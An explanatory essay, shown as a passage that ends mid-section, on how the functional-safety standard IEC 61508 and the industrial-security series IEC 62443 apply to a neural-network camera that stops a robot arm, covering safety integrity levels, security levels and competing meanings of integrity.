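# Applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 to machine-learning components: high integrity in safety and security

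## The two standards and the component they are asked to cover

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. Such equipment includes guard interlocks that stop a blade, emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, and railway signalling. IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, the computers and networks that run factories, power stations and waterworks. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes both, and both were developed for electronics and software that people design step by step. Neural networks that classify images are now candidates for the same equipment, but they fit the standards badly as written. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, mature functional safety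 standards do not deal with AI technology, and some forbid it.

### Functional safety and IEC 61508

IEC 61508 builds on a few definitions. Harm means physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade, and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as a hand reaching the blade while it spins. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The machine or plant in question is called the equipment under control. A safe state is a condition of that equipment in which the risk is tolerable. For most machines this means standstill, but an aircraft in flight cannot just stop. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context and at the current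 state of the art, and it is never zero.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a device responding correctly to its input. The IEC's basic guide for newcomers (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor that may overheat. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to respond to anything. Good practice under the standard is to design the hazard out first, then add guards and protective devices, which include safety functions, and inform users last.

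The guide's other example is a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift for cleaning. A hazard analysis determines that once the cover rises by 5 mm, a circuit must cut the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A risk assessment determines how dependable that action must be, based on whether a failure would cause a bruise or the loss of a hand and on how often anyone lifts the cover. IEC calls these the safety function requirements and the safety integrity requirements, respectively, and a specification needs both. A safety integrity requirement specifies one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the guide sets SIL 2 for the blade. The level applies to everything the function needs to work, including the cover switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake.

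IEC 61508 organises engineering work as a lifecycle. The draft third edition of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets out the phases in order. Engineers describe the equipment and set the boundary of the analysis. They identify hazards, estimate risks, and write the overall safety requirements, then allocate some to electrical, electronic or programmable systems and the rest to other measures such as a fence. They plan operation, validation and installation before building anything. Next they write the safety requirements specification for the system itself, then realise the system, following Part 2 for hardware and Part 3 for software. Part 1 also covers the later phases of installation, validation, operation, maintenance, modification and disposal. Parts 4 to 7 contain definitions, example methods for determining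 a SIL, guidelines for Parts 2 and 3, and an overview of techniques. A trained neural network is software under Part 3 and runs on hardware covered by Part 2, and the hazard analysis in Part 1 determines what it has to do.

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010). The project entry for the next edition (IEC, 2026, under the same title as the draft) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new scope adds a clarification on AI. It still requires engineers to consider malicious acts during the hazard and risk analysis, but refers them to IEC 62443 for protective measures.

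### Security and IEC 62443

*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack beyond that boundary, which researchers demonstrated on a mobile transport robot able to carry 250 kg. The robot's laser scanners detect obstacles, and a safety controller cuts power to the motors when one comes too close. The robot's own wireless network and its safety controller both still had default passwords, and nothing separated the two. An attacker within radio range could download the safety program, edit it to ignore the scanners' signals, and load it back. The robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. An attacker could disable the emergency stop the same way. No component had worn out, and the original safety program worked as its designers intended. The manufacturer has since fixed the vulnerability.

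IEC 62443 addresses such threats. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body, began the work, and its ISA99 committee now develops the series with an IEC working group. According to ISA's *Quick Start Guide*, the ISA and IEC versions have identical technical content. Industry has its own series partly because office practice does not suit industrial equipment. In the lecture *IEC 62443(-4-1/2)*, Haab (2025) says that industrial equipment typically lasts 10 to 20 years, compared with two or three in an office, and that a security patch can need long planning where installing it may interrupt production. The series covers people and policies as well as hardware and software. According to Microchip's *The Structure and Contents of the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, it has 14 documents in four tiers: general matters, policies and procedures, systems, and components.

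The IEC 62443 series divides responsibility among three roles. The product supplier provides the parts, the system integrator assembles and configures the control system and puts it into service at the plant, and the asset owner operates the plant. A handbook from VDE Verlag lists their duties: suppliers must develop products in a way that limits vulnerabilities, integrators must use the products' security capabilities, and owners must maintain organisational measures, including continuous risk analysis and incident plans. One firm can hold several roles. According to its *IEC 62443 Standard* page, Phoenix Contact, a maker of industrial controllers, acts in all three because it sells components, builds systems and runs its own production. The page also describes a basic assumption of the series, that all three roles must act and none can provide security alone.

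The series divides a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with common security needs, and a conduit is a communication path between zones. The procedure in Part 3-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), is to define the system under consideration, partition it into zones and conduits, assess the risk and set a target security level for each, and document the resulting requirements. A security level (SL) grades protection by the kind of attacker it has to withstand. *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, a white paper from ISAGCA, an industry alliance under ISA, assigns the partitioning and the choice of target level to the asset owner. If the transport robot's safety controller had been in its own zone, behind a conduit that admitted only the traffic it needed, the wireless password alone would not have been enough to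 reach it.

The series sets requirements for how an organisation works and for what a product can do. Part 4-1 contains process requirements for product suppliers, and Haab lists its eight practices: security management, specification of security requirements, secure design, secure implementation, verification and validation testing, handling of security issues, update management, and guidelines for users. Part 4-2 contains technical requirements for components. Most of these are generic, with variations for software applications, embedded devices, host devices such as an operator's workstation, and network devices. A supplier who wants a product's technical capabilities certified must first follow the Part 4-1 development process.

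### How a neural network classifier works

A machine that people sometimes approach, such as an industrial robot arm, may have a danger zone around it that a camera monitors. A classifier, which is a trained neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, labels each image by whether a person is in the zone. If the label is "person", the machine stops.

To the network, an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale camera; a picture of 640 by 480 pixels gives 307,200 of them. Doran (2022), in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, describes the basic element, the artificial neuron, as a multiply-accumulate unit. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple rectifying step. In a common form, with an added offset $b$, the output is

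$$a = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\right).$$

Many such units side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of contrast, later ones to larger shapes. The last layer has one unit per class and produces one raw score for each, here $z_{\text{person}}$ and $z_{\text{clear}}$. A final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

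$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With raw scores of 0.5 for "person" and 2.5 for "clear", softmax gives about 0.12 and 0.88. The designer decides, outside the network, what threshold stops the machine. If the threshold for "person" is 0.1, the machine stops, whereas it would keep running if it stopped only when "person" had the larger number.

Most classifiers have no output for "don't know". If dust covers the lens, the image holds no evidence either way, but the two scores still add up to one because softmax divides by their total whatever the input. A designer can add a rule around the network, for instance to stop the machine unless the score for "clear" exceeds 0.95. This helps when the scores reflect uncertainty, but often they don't. A network can give a high score to the wrong class, or to an image unlike any in its training data.

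Nobody types the weights in. Developers collect images and label each one "person" or "clear", which makes this supervised learning. The network starts from more or less random weights and processes a batch of labelled images. A loss function $L$ measures how far its outputs lie from the labels; a usual choice for a single image is $L = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$, which is near zero when the right class gets a score near one and grows without limit as that score approaches zero. Back-propagation then works from the output layer back to the input and calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it,

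$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, and goes on to the next batch. Training takes anything from hours to weeks.

Developers hold back part of the data, about 30% in Doran's account, for validation. They run the trained network on these images and, if they don't like the results, train it again or change the number of layers and the connections between them. Doran writes that how soon this converges depends largely on the implementer's intuition and experience. Repeated choices slowly fit the network to the validation images too, which is one reason to keep a separate test set for the end. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a set of slides by Norwegian safety researchers, shows this three-way split into training, validation and test data. Once the developers are satisfied, they deploy the network to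 the target computer, where it normally runs with its weights fixed. In operation, each image passes through the layers once.

Nobody writes down what a person looks like at any point in this process. This makes the method useful, because people who could state a person's visual features as rules would have little need of it. It also means that the training data fill much of the role that a specification has in ordinary software. If no training image shows a person crouching, or a person behind a large panel, the code contains no record of the omission.

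An attacker can also exploit the route from data to decision in two ways that matter here. An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered to make a classifier get it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves incorrectly, for instance by relabelling some images of people as "clear".

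### The danger-zone camera under both standards

In IEC 61508 terms, the robot arm is the equipment under control, its movement is the hazard, and the hazardous event is a person coming within reach while it moves. The safe state is standstill, and the safety function is to stop the arm whenever a person is in the danger zone. Myklebust and colleagues divide a safety function of this type into sensor, logic and final element. Here the camera is the sensor, the classifier and its threshold are the logic, and a power switch with a brake is the final element. The classifier can raise a false alarm, which stops production unnecessarily, or miss a person in the danger zone, which is dangerous because the safety function then doesn't stop the arm.

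This specification differs from the blade cover's in the condition that triggers the stop. Engineers can specify the arm's stopping time as exactly as before. The blade cover's trigger was a length, and a switch either closes or does not when the cover has risen by 5 mm. No comparable measurement defines "a person is in the zone", so the trigger now depends on what the network has learned from its training images.

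Under IEC 62443, the factory is the asset owner, the firm that builds the robot cell is the system integrator, and the company that sells the camera with its trained network is a product supplier. The camera and safety controller might share one zone and the office network might form another, with new versions of the trained network arriving through a conduit between them. Under Part 4-2, the camera is an embedded device, while a classifier sold as a program for someone else's computer would be a software application. Part 4-1 applies to the development process of whoever trains the network.

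Doran treats the two standards together because he thinks both need a property he calls high integrity as a basis. Whether they do depends on what each standard means by integrity. A blade guard that works on demand and a controller that nobody has tampered with may or may not have the same property. There is also the practical question of which existing requirements a network like the one behind the camera can meet, given that its behaviour comes from data. Safety and security may also diverge over the same component, because an attacker can choose when to interfere with it, unlike dust on a lens.

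## What integrity means in IEC 61508 and in IEC 62443

In IEC 61508, integrity describes how likely equipment is to work when someone's safety depends on it, while in IEC 62443 it describes protection against unauthorised change. Each standard has a four-level scale, so a data sheet can list "SIL 2" next to "SL 2" for the same camera, although the two ratings concern different events and are based on different evidence.

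### Safety integrity in IEC 61508

In a draft of the first edition of Part 4, IEC (1997) defined safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs the required safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time. Johnson quotes the same wording in a lecture slide, *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*. A safety-related system is everything that carries out the function, which here means the whole chain from the camera to the brake.

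The probability means little unless the function, the conditions and the period are specified. The function might be to stop the arm within a set time whenever a person is in the zone. The conditions might include a range of lighting and temperature and the kinds of clothing workers wear. If the documents assume that the lamps are on, the claimed probability does not apply to a night shift in the dark. The word "all" means that the claim has to hold at the edges of the stated range as well as on an average day. The period might be the planned service life, after which worn parts would make the figure too optimistic.

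The same draft distinguishes between fault, error and failure, terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. A failure is the end of the unit's ability to perform a required function. If the training images showed nobody crouching, the network has a fault from its first day in service. If someone crouches in the zone and the network outputs "clear", that output is an error. If the arm keeps moving as a result, the safety function has failed. A camera delivers many images a second, so one wrong label may do no harm if the network labels the next image correctly. A dangerous miss is a classifier error that leaves the safety function unperformed when someone needs it.

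Only dangerous failures count towards safety integrity: those that could leave the safety system unable to act or in a hazardous state. A false alarm that stops the arm is a safe failure. A camera system that never let the arm move could therefore meet any safety integrity target, even though it would be useless in a factory.

### The four safety integrity levels

Part 1 links each of the four SILs to a target failure measure, whose unit depends on how often the function has to act. In the 1997 draft, IEC defined low demand as at most one demand a year and at most twice the frequency of proof tests, which are periodic tests that reveal hidden failures. Anything more frequent is high demand or continuous operation. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant typically works in low demand mode, but the blade cover does not if workers lift it every day.

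| SIL | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. The smallest values in the table, $10^{-5}$ on demand and $10^{-9}$ per hour, are also the lowest targets that IEC sets for a function that relies on a single safety-related system. A note in the 2010 edition describes them as what relatively complex systems can currently achieve and adds that simpler designs may do better. The 1997 draft defines a low-complexity system as one where engineers know how each component can fail and can completely determine what the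 system does when it has a fault. Its example is a set of limit switches that cut the power to a motor, which is similar to the blade cover example, whereas a camera connected to a computer does not meet the definition.

The two units follow from how hidden failures cause harm. A shutdown valve that has seized looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it or tests it. Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ and a proof test every $T$ hours finds and repairs them. At time $t$ after a test, the probability that the valve has already failed is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that product is small. The average over the interval is

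$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With one dangerous failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is about $4.4 \times 10^{-3}$, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing the same valve only every five years raises the result to about $2.2 \times 10^{-2}$, which is in the SIL 1 band. Monthly tests would bring it into the SIL 3 band. The level therefore depends partly on how the plant maintains the equipment.

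When people rely on a function many times a day, a dangerous failure is almost always followed by a demand before a proof test can find it, so the useful measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The two columns agree where they meet, at one demand a year. That is roughly $10^{-4}$ demands per hour, and multiplying it by the SIL 2 band for low demand gives $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ per hour, which is the SIL 2 band for high demand.

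At the weak end of SIL 2, a function fails dangerously about once in $10^6$ hours, or about 114 years, which is far longer than any robot lasts. But if 1,000 robot cells with such a function run around the clock, there would be about nine dangerous failures a year among them. At the strong end of SIL 2, there would be about one a year.

### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation, such as a capacitor drying out, a solder joint cracking, or a memory cell losing its ability to hold a value. According to IEC's 1997 draft, components degrade through different mechanisms at different speeds, and manufacturing tolerances spread their failures over time. Equipment with many components therefore fails at a predictable rate, even though nobody can tell when a given unit will fail. Manufacturers can count failures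 and publish the rates, which engineers can use in calculations like the one above.

A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. Replacing the part with an identical one usually does not help. The draft's examples of causes are all human errors, whether in the safety requirements specification, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of hardware, or in the design and implementation of software. Anyone who can reproduce the cause can also reproduce the failure. The standard classifies every failure of a safety-related system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure.

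The camera can have both random hardware failures and systematic failures. If a memory cell sticks and corrupts one of the network's weights, that is a random hardware failure. If the training set has no photographs of crouching people, the resulting failures are systematic. Every camera with the same network will tend to miss the same people, so replacing the unit does not help. Dust on the lens can cause either kind of failure. The failure is random if the seal degraded with age and let the dust in, and systematic if someone mistakenly left dust out of the specification.

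Software has only systematic failures. It does not wear out, and according to a note in the draft, it cannot be maintained, only modified. A program in the same state with the same input gives the same output, so whether it fails tomorrow depends on whether it receives an input that triggers a fault. Such inputs arrive with some frequency, which could be treated as a failure rate, and the draft itself defines the safety integrity of software as a measure of likelihood. But this rate is hard to measure. Engineers would have to know how often each kind of input will occur in service, or run tests long enough for the rare ones to appear. At the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, such a test would take centuries on one machine. A classifier makes errors often enough to count, so measuring a failure rate may be practical for that kind of software.

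Safety integrity has two parts: hardware safety integrity, which covers random hardware failures, and systematic safety integrity, which covers systematic failures. Engineers can usually calculate the first but not the second, even though IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as a probability that includes all causes of failure.

According to the introduction to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard nevertheless allows engineers to claim that a safety function has reached its target failure measure if they have met all the standard's requirements. The requirements against systematic faults rest on "experience and judgement" from industrial practice. A SIL 2 claim of fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour therefore rests on a calculation for the hardware, but people accept the same figure for the software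 because its developers followed a prescribed way of working. This is reasonable to the extent that earlier products built this way have rarely failed. Those products were mostly programs that people wrote line by line, so their record is much weaker evidence about networks that learn from data.

### Why software has a systematic capability

The second edition of IEC 61508 introduced systematic capability, a measure from 1 to 4 of confidence that an element is free enough of systematic faults for a given SIL. An element is a part of the system, such as a sensor, a controller or a piece of software. An element with systematic capability 2 is suitable for functions up to SIL 2 as far as systematic faults are concerned, provided the integrator follows the supplier's instructions. Developers earn the grade by applying the techniques in Parts 2 and 3, which recommend more techniques, and recommend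 them more strongly, as the level rises.

Systematic capability does not specify a failure rate. IEC's 1997 draft still gave software its own safety integrity level (SIL), and "SIL 2 software" is easy to misread as a program that fails less than once in a million hours. The distinction evidently still causes trouble, since IEC lists a clearer separation between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability achieved among the main changes in the draft third edition of Part 2.

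Under a note in the draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but the part does not receive a final SIL. The supplier of a neural-network classifier could therefore claim that the network is suitable for use in a SIL 2 function, but not that the network itself has SIL 2. Under another note, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs AI software, for each of the three classes into which the standard will sort such software. This means engineers can give the processor an ordinary hardware failure rate, regardless of how they assess the network's weights.

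### System integrity in IEC 62443

In IEC 62443, integrity is one of the seven foundational requirements under which Part 4-2, published by IEC in 2019, groups the technical requirements for components. A European draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-2, dated February 2026, describes what each one covers. The amendment would align the part with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and its wording may still change. The camera examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

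| Foundational requirement | What it covers | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control (IAC) | Establishing who or what wants access | The technician who logs in; the safety controller on the network |
| Use control (UC) | Limiting users to their privileges and monitoring what they do | Permission to view images without permission to load a new network |
| System integrity (SI) | Protection against unauthorised manipulation or modification | The weights, the stop threshold and the stop signal |
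| Data confidentiality (DC) | Preventing unauthorised disclosure | Images of workers |
| Restricted data flow (RDF) | Separating networks and limiting unnecessary traffic | The path between office and robot cell |
| Timely response to events (TRE) | Reporting violations and acting on them | An alert after a changed configuration |
| Resource availability (RA) | Keeping essential functions running | Classifying images during a flood of network traffic |

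System integrity includes the component and its sub-components, internal operation and internal communication. The description does not cover whether the component worked correctly before anyone altered it. A camera whose neural network fails to detect crouching people still has system integrity as long as nobody has altered it.

The draft amendment divides system integrity into numbered component requirements. Their numbering follows the system requirements in Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), which cover a whole control system. For example, communication integrity is 3.1 in both parts. The amendment would delete the separate chapters for software applications, embedded devices, host devices and network devices, so that one list applies to every component. The following table shows most of that list and the security level at which each obligation begins to apply.

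| Component requirement | From SL 1 | Added at SL 2 | Added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Communication integrity | Integrity checks on transmitted information | Proof that received information is authentic | |
| 3.2 Protection from malicious code | Prevention and detection | Reporting which version of the protection is in use | |
| 3.4 Software and information integrity | Checks on stored software, configuration and other information, with records and reports | Authenticity checks on the same items | SL 3: automatic alert |
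| 3.5 Input validation | Resilience against invalid input | | |
| 3.6 Deterministic output | Predetermined output state if an attack prevents normal operation | | |
| 3.7 Error handling | Error messages that give nothing away to an attacker | | |
| 3.8 Session integrity | | Unique session identifiers that expire at the end of a session | |
| 3.9 Protection of audit information | | Protection of logs from unauthorised access, change and deletion | SL 4: write-once storage |
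| 3.10 Support for updates | Ability to install updates | Authenticity and integrity checks before installation; automatic download, notification or scheduling | |
| 3.11 Physical tamper resistance | | Resistance and detection | SL 3: automatic notification |
| 3.12 Supplier's roots of trust | | Protection of the keys and data that such checks start from | |

Two further requirements cover the asset owner's roots of trust and the integrity of the boot process. Requirement 3.3, on verifying security functions, exists only at system level.

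The move from SL 1 to SL 2 is largely a move from checking integrity to checking authenticity. A checksum is a number computed from a file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. It catches accidental changes well, but an attacker who can change the file can often compute a new checksum too. A digital signature needs a secret key, so a valid one shows that the file came from whoever holds the key. By checking for the supplier's signature, the camera can detect a weights file that someone else produced, even if its checksum matches.

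Requirement 3.4 also covers only detection. The component must check integrity and record and report the results, but the text does not require it to refuse an altered file. If the transport robot's safety controller had met only this requirement, it could have reported the manipulated safety program and then run it. The checks on updates (3.10) and on the boot process address this problem more directly.

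A measurement that changes on its way from a sensor to a receiver violates communication integrity, whether the cause is an attack or an accident. IEC mentions that electromagnetic interference, temperature and vibration can corrupt transmitted data, and suggests shielded cables and connectors as a remedy.

Input validation checks the syntax, length and meaning of an input, for instance to catch out-of-range values, invalid characters or incomplete data. For an image, this could mean checking that it has the right size and that each pixel value is in the permitted range. An adversarial example can pass these checks because every altered pixel still has a permitted value.

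Deterministic output is the requirement closest to the safe state in IEC 61508. If an attack prevents normal operation, the outputs must go to a predetermined state. The draft offers three options: no power, the last known good value, or a fixed value. In the robot cell, if the last good output was "clear" and the camera holds it, the arm keeps moving while the camera is effectively blind. Holding the last value still satisfies the security requirement, and only the hazard analysis under IEC 61508 shows that it is the wrong option here.

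### Security levels

ISAGCA describes the security levels (SLs) in the table above by the violations they protect against. SL 1 protects against casual or coincidental violation, such as an employee changing a setting by mistake. The higher levels protect against intentional violation. SL 2 covers attackers with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation. SL 4 covers attackers with the same means and skills as those in SL 3 but with extended resources and high motivation. No level has a probability or rate attached.

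Sources differ on what a security level means for a product. According to PLCnext's *Security Levels*, a help page for industrial controllers, the standard defines a level as a degree of confidence that a system is free of vulnerabilities and works as intended. ISAGCA describes a level as protection against a class of attacker. IEC's draft amendment would define it as a set of measures that supports a degree of risk reduction. This last definition is the most modest and probably the easiest to defend, because an assessor can verify that a camera has a set of measures, but nobody can verify that it has no vulnerabilities left.

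The series also separates three uses of the same scale. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* starts with the asset owner's target level (SL-T). The owner and the integrator then buy components and subsystems, each with a capability level (SL-C). Once the system is in place, the owner evaluates the achieved level (SL-A) and checks that it is at least as high as the target. Microchip describes a single target for the whole system, while Part 3-2 has one for each zone and conduit.

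Each of these levels is really seven numbers. The draft amendment gives a component a value from 0 to 4 for every foundational requirement, where 0 means no requirements. In the order of the earlier table (IAC, UC, SI, DC, RDF, TRE, RA), the owner of the robot cell might set this target for the camera's zone:

$$\text{SL-T} = (2,\; 2,\; 3,\; 1,\; 2,\; 2,\; 3).$$

The owner worries most about someone altering the camera or knocking it out, and not much about someone seeing the images. The finished system meets the target if

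$$\text{SL-A}_i \ge \text{SL-T}_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, 7.$$

A camera with capability 2 on every requirement, which a salesperson would call an SL 2 camera, exceeds what the owner needs for confidentiality but falls short on system integrity and availability. The surplus does not make up for the shortfall, because each requirement is compared separately. For the same reason, two cameras may have no overall ranking if one is stronger on integrity and the other on access control, which a single figure on a data sheet would not show.

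The integrator can close some gaps with measures outside the component. The draft allows a component to meet several requirements with such measures, for example a firewall that scans incoming data for malicious code, if the supplier documents what is needed. A capability level therefore depends on assumptions about the installation, much as safety integrity depends on stated conditions. If the plant removes the firewall, the capability level on the data sheet no longer applies to the installed camera.

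### The camera at SIL 2 and at SL 2

Suppose the risk assessment has set SIL 2 for the function that stops the arm, and operators enter the zone several times per shift. The function then works in high demand mode, and its dangerous failures must stay below $10^{-6}$ per hour over the whole chain. With invented but plausible rates for undetected dangerous hardware failures, the sum might be

$$\underbrace{1.5 \times 10^{-7}}_{\text{camera}} + \underbrace{3 \times 10^{-7}}_{\text{computer}} + \underbrace{2 \times 10^{-7}}_{\text{switch and brake}} = 6.5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

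This rate is within the SIL 2 band. Part 2 also restricts the hardware architecture, for example by setting the number of faults it must tolerate, so a low rate is not enough on its own.

This hardware calculation does not include the network's weights, so the result would be the same for a network with random weights. Evidence that the camera recognises people must therefore come entirely from the systematic side, where each element, including the classifier, needs a systematic capability of at least 2 unless the architecture compensates for a shortfall. If the classifier cannot achieve that capability by the existing route, the hardware calculation remains valid but does not support a SIL 2 claim for the function.

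If the same camera had SL 2 on all seven requirements, the buyer would know that each person who logs in has an individual identity, and that the camera and the safety controller authenticate each other before they exchange data. Nobody could use the factory test port without authorisation, and the camera would check that an update is authentic before installing it. These measures reduce the risk from someone with generic skills and little money or motivation, such as a visitor who tries default passwords from a list. Logging in with a default password takes generic skills, but the attack on the transport robot also involved rewriting a safety program. That takes knowledge of industrial controllers, which IEC 62443 attributes to the attacker at SL 3.

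None of the seven requirements includes a test of whether the camera detects people. A badly trained neural network with a valid signature could pass them. Conversely, a function that reached SIL 2 before anyone connected it to a network may have a default password that gives anyone on that network full control.

Going from SIL 2 to SIL 3 reduces the permitted frequency of dangerous failures by a factor of ten, whereas going from SL 2 to SL 3 means preparing for a more capable attacker, with no ratio between the two levels. For system integrity, the draft amendment adds only two obligations at SL 3, an automatic alert about unauthorised changes and a notification of physical tampering. The input validation requirement is the same from SL 1 to SL 4.

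For this reason nobody can convert a SIL into a security level, or a security level into a SIL. If the factory opens the robot cell to remote maintenance over the internet, the arm can't injure people more severely than before and the required SIL may well stay at 2, but the owner has good reason to raise the target security level. If the factory doubles the arm's speed, the hazard analysis may lead to SIL 3 while the likely attackers stay the same. The owner would still have to review the target security level, because a successful attack could now do more harm.

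The levels also change differently over time. A component's failure rate stays roughly constant over its planned life, and the maintenance plan covers what happens after that. An attack that requires an expert today may require only generic skills once somebody publishes a tool for it, so an unchanged camera can suddenly lose protection.

Systematic capability is the closest counterpart in IEC 61508 to a security level in IEC 62443. Both apply to software and grade a component by what its developers did and built into it, and neither comes with a failure rate. Systematic capability addresses developers' mistakes, whereas a security level addresses people who may want the camera to fail.

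## High integrity as a property common to safety and security

Doran writes that both standards, when implemented, require "the property termed 'high-integrity' as a basis". He discusses neural networks under that heading because he thinks safety and security have enough in common that one discussion of integrity is more constructive than two, as long as it points out where they differ. If he is right, a camera maker could do much of the work for its safety and security assessments at the same time.

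"High integrity" does not appear to be a defined term in either IEC 61508 or IEC 62443. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as a probability. IEC 62443 defines integrity in Part 1-1, more broadly than in the system integrity requirement of Part 4-2. The Part 1-1 definition, quoted in the book chapter *Integrity*, describes a quality of a system that reflects the correctness and reliability of its operating system, the completeness of its protection mechanisms and the consistency of its stored data. According to an accompanying note, security specialists often use the word more narrowly, to mean protection against unauthorised modification or destruction of information.

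### Three possible meanings

High integrity could mean that a system does what its specification requires. This is close to safety integrity in IEC 61508.

Integrity could also mean that nothing has improperly altered the system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as "absence of improper system alterations". The paper lists integrity as an attribute of both dependability, with reliability, availability, safety and maintainability, and security, with availability and confidentiality. *Integrity* explains "improper" as "unauthorised". Alterations caused by stray radiation are also unauthorised, so the definition can cover accidents as well as attacks.

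High integrity could also mean that the development was rigorous and traceable, so that an assessor can follow each part of the product back to a requirement, a decision and a test. Systematic capability in IEC 61508 grades something similar, and Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 requires suppliers to develop products this way.

*Integrity* points out that the existing definitions describe different types of thing. In IEC 61508, integrity is a number between 0 and 1. In IEC 62443 it is a quality of a system, and for Avižienis and colleagues it is a state of the world in which every change so far has been proper. *Integrity* proposes two notions instead. A system has functional integrity if the behaviour that contributes to its requirements stays the same. It has information integrity if the information in it agrees with the real world, or follows correctly from other information that does.

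Doran uses "integrity" in all three ways. He divides the making of a classifier into a dataset environment, a modelling environment and a target environment, and looks for threats to integrity in each. He writes that a biased choice of images harms the model's integrity even if nobody has tampered with anything. Deliberate mislabelling, which is an alteration, also harms it. The modelling tools need to be qualified so that their output is deterministic and traceable, which is a matter of rigour. On the target computer, he discusses the integrity of memory, timing and the platform, where platform integrity means that the calculations are correct. "High integrity" therefore covers several properties in his paper, and a reader has to choose one before checking whether both standards need it.

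### The argument for engineering integrity once

Doran does not set his argument out in steps, but a reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Safety and security both need unaltered data, code and memory, and predictable timing.
2. One set of measures can provide all of these.
3. A manufacturer can therefore engineer integrity once and use the result in both assessments.

Premise 1 is largely true. A mislabelled training image or a changed instruction can make the camera miss someone, whether the change was accidental or deliberate. Doran calls memory integrity fundamental to both disciplines. Safety and security engineers both worry about programs that reserve memory while running, and he notes that researchers have documented attacks on every level of a graphics processor's memory.

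Timing fits less well. The arm has to stop within a set time, so a safety engineer wants to know the longest and shortest time the classifier can take, and Doran's measurements show that the time varies on a graphics processor. His security example is a covert channel, a hidden way to pass information, which attackers have built using programs that run at the same time on one processor. This is a confidentiality problem. A late stop signal also matters for security, but it comes under resource availability. Timing therefore matters to both disciplines, but a measure that satisfies one may do little for the other.

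Premise 2 is more doubtful, because many measures, such as the checksum and lockstep, assume that faults are accidental. Lockstep is the established way to check that a program executes correctly. Two processors run the same code, and a comparator triggers a reset if their outputs differ. This catches a fault in one processor, but it does not detect that an attacker has replaced the weights file both processors load, because both then produce the same wrong outputs.

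### A flipped bit in a weight

A single flipped bit is the best case for Doran's thesis, because the physical event can be exactly the same whether radiation or an attacker causes it. Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit $s$ for the sign, five bits for the exponent $e$ and ten for the fraction $m$:

$$w = (-1)^s \cdot 2^{\,e-15}\left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

For any weight between −1 and 1, the top bit of the exponent is 0. If it flips to 1, $e$ rises by 16 and the weight grows by a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. If the lowest bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight changes by at most 0.1%.

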